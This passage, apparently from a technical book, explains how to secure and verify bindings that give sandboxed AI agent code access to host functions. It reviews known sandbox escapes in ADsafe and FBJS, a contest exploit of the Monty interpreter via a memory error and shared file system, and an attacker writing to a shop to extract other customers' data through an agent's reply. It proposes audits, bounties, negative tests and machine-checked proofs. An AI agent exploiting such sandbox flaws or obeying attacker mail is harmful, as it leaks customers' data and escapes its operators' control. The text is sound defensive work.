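The most important assumptions are about the two functions that Cajita programs use to read and write properties. The reading function must never return `eval`, built-in methods that may write to their own object, such as `push`, or the few methods that can return the page's global object. The writing function must change only the property it names. These are taming decisions, so the theorem holds only if somebody has tamed the built-in objects correctly.

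The theorem also can't prove that a wrapper is correct, because its limit on a capability's authority includes everything reachable from that capability, regardless of what the objects along the way permit. By that measure, even a correct `OrderReader` has authority to delete orders, because it holds a reference to a collection that can delete them. The theorem can show that two sessions are isolated if they share nothing. Sessions on the Hack Monty server shared a file system, so they didn't meet that condition, and no property of the interpreter could have compensated.

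While working out what authority each expression should have, Maffeis and colleagues found faults in two systems already in use. One was ADsafe, Yahoo!'s library for running advertisers' scripts inside a page:

- A library function returned the page's global object when a script called it in an unexpected way.
- Another function checked the name of the element that a script wanted to create and then used the name. The script could supply an object that gave a harmless name for the check and a forbidden one for the use.
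- A third function returned an object that led directly to the page's real nodes.

ADsafe's author fixed all three. For the element names, the researchers suggested a table that maps each permitted name to an element, like the shop's dictionary of reports. The other system, Facebook's FBJS, let applications change functions they all shared. Two applications could pass messages through these functions, and a single application could take control of the whole sandbox.

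### Checking the wrapper's code

To certify a wrapper, a tool has to analyse what the wrapper's code does with every possible argument. Taly and colleagues built such a tool, ENCAP, which takes the source of a library that a host exposes to untrusted code and a list of objects that must not leak. It then works out which objects each variable and property might refer to. It ignores the order in which statements run, so its results hold whatever order an attacker calls the methods in.

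For the log, ENCAP assumes that an attacker can pass any text as the position, including the name of one of the array's methods, so it reports that the array may leak. It would give the same warning if the host checked that the position was a number but ENCAP couldn't detect the check. Programmers can avoid such false alarms by annotating the property access as numeric.

Taly and colleagues proved that ENCAP never misses a leak when the code is written in a restricted version of JavaScript that they defined. This language has no getters or setters, every built-in object except the global object is immutable, and each call to `eval` must declare which outside variables the evaluated text may use. No browser ran the language directly, so a page needed a start-up script and a checker to enforce these rules.

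ENCAP found a leak in ADsafe that had gone unnoticed despite several years of scrutiny. The leak let a script get the page's `document` object. After the researchers repaired the library, ENCAP verified that none of the listed objects could leak. This guarantee covers only references to those objects, so ENCAP would approve a function that reads any file and returns its text.

In *ADsafety*, Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2015) used types to check the same library, ADsafe. Nobody had written down a precise definition of safety for it, so they first worked one out by corresponding with ADsafe's author. Under this definition, advertisers' scripts must not load new code, affect the page outside their own region, hold a reference to a real DOM node, or communicate with one another.

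Next they defined a type called `Widget` to describe every value that a script could hold. It includes numbers, text, functions that take and return `Widget` values, and objects without certain dangerous fields, but not real nodes. If the library type-checks with every argument from a script and every value it returns typed as `Widget`, no script can get a real node from it. The check takes about 20 seconds, so a developer can run it after every change.

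The type checker revealed several bugs. Once those were fixed, the researchers proved most of what they had set out to prove. They assumed that the rest of the page doesn't add anything to JavaScript's built-in objects, but acknowledged that real pages often do. They also had to infer the `Widget` type from the behaviour of ADsafe's script checker, because its rules existed only as code.

Python developers can borrow the idea by defining one type for everything that may cross the boundary:

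```python
type Data = (None | bool | int | float | str
             | list[Data] | dict[str, Data])
```

If every host function declares that it returns `Data`, a type checker will reject one that returns an `Order`. This check doesn't prove that the functions return only `Data`, because Python's type checkers accept anything that a library labels `Any` and accept a `NavigableString` as text.

ADsafe's library is only about 1,800 lines long, and Politz and colleagues still found it hard to review by hand. It contains around 50 assertions, 40 type tests and 60 calls to the page's own methods, and a mistake in any of these might matter. An outside team that reviewed Caja, a larger system, complained that no map listed its invariants and showed where the code enforced them. A developer can write such a map for a set of bindings in an hour or so. For the shop's mail tools, it might look like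 this:

| Rule | Where the code enforces it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code sees only Support mail | `search` tests each message's folder; `find` accepts only issued handles | Negative test with a query for another folder |
| A reply goes only to the sender | `draft` takes the address from the message | Stored list shows no recipient parameter |
| No live object leaves the host | `search` builds each record field by field | Walk |
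| A handle works in one session only | `make_mail_tools` creates the table | Negative test with two sessions |

### The DarpaBrowser review

Human reviewers can find mistakes that tests miss. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a security review of E and the DarpaBrowser, as Miller notes in his acknowledgements. Wagner and Tribble, who analysed the browser's architecture, found several methods that E's taming database allowed by mistake. Testing with a hostile renderer can't be expected to reveal such mistakes unless the renderer's author thinks to try those methods.

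One part of the browser's design helped reviewers. Koppmann describes a component called the PowerBox, which mediated between applications and the user over access to files and other resources. The developers kept it small and had it audited. The rest of the system was larger but didn't have the authority to do much damage. A host can imitate this by putting all its host functions in one module and giving no other code in the session access to credentials.

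The taming database was outside the PowerBox and determined which Java methods any application could call, so a single wrong entry could give authority to unaudited code. Reviewers of bindings for agent code should therefore read the wrappers' lists of permitted members as carefully as the code that holds the passwords. These lists are dull to read and their lines look alike, which may be why competent people got several of E's entries wrong.

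### Bounties as evidence

A bounty pays people to attack the bindings, and they can choose their attacks deliberately, which random testing can't do. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but a round without one is harder to interpret because the outcome depends on the prize, the length of the contest and who took part. Someone with a valuable attack may also choose not to submit it.

Hack Monty exposed the shared file system on the contest server as well as the memory fault in the interpreter. Bounties can thus find faults in bindings, but only in those on the server, so a company that binds its own order system learns little about that system from such a contest.

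Such a company could run its own contest on a copy of the host, with invented customers and a secret planted behind each rule in its map. Planted secrets make success easy to judge, but they lead entrants to focus on reading data, so the company would also have to offer prizes for sending mail or deleting orders to test whether agent code can do those things. It could also have a coding agent attack the bindings before each release, which costs much less than a contest and can keep up with code changes. If an attack finds no flaws, that result applies only to the version tested.

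### Machine-checked proofs for bindings

Proofs have so far been rare because they took experts so long. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's article, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, describes a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

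The absence of memory errors means much the same thing for every library, and it would be valuable in an interpreter, since the attack that won Hack Monty's first round relied on a memory error. Faults in bindings depend instead on what the host's owner wants agent code to access. For example, a function that returns any file the caller names can be free of memory errors and violate no other general property, and be wrong only because the owner wanted agent code to see fewer files.

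Somebody therefore has to specify the following before a model can prove anything useful about a binding:

1. What agent code can do at the boundary.
2. What the bindings may reveal and change.
3. How the libraries and services behind them behave.

The first item is much easier in an interpreter with its own objects. In Monty, a proof can treat agent code as an arbitrary sequence of calls with arbitrary data, without describing the Python language. In a shared-object interpreter, the proof would have to describe every operation on every kind of Python object, including reflection.

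For the shop's mail tools, the second item might be a statement about every mailbox and every sequence of calls to `search`, `read` and `draft`:

- Every sender, subject and body that the calls return belongs to a message in the Support folder.
- Every new draft has one recipient, the sender of such a message.
- Nothing else in the mailbox changes.

Even this short statement raises questions that the code left open. If an employee moves a message out of Support after `search` has returned it, the handle still works, so `read` would return the text of a message no longer in the folder. The developer has to decide whether to change the statement or make `read` check the folder again. The last rule may also be false, because many mail servers mark a message as read when a program fetches its text.

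The third item remains an assumption, because a proof would take for granted that `message.folder` is accurate and that `client.draft` saves a message without sending it. If an update to the mail library makes either assumption false, the proof will still pass the checker but will no longer describe the software the shop is running.

A proof can also succeed and still leave the shop exposed, because the three rules don't restrict what a draft contains. An attacker who writes to the shop could still get another customer's order details in the reply. To prevent this, the developer would need a rule about which customers' information may appear in which reply, and the current tools don't satisfy such a rule. A model could suggest the rule, but a person who knows the business has to read it, because a proof checker doesn't check whether the rule is adequate.

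The best candidates for proofs are therefore parts that many hosts share and whose rules don't depend on a particular business. A handle table must return only objects it issued to the same session. A mounted directory must never open a file outside itself. Conversion code must never let the two sides share a mutable object. Each rule can be stated in a sentence, and a single proof would cover every application that uses the code. For a host function that only one company uses, a careful reading and a few negative tests are usually a better use of time than a proof.
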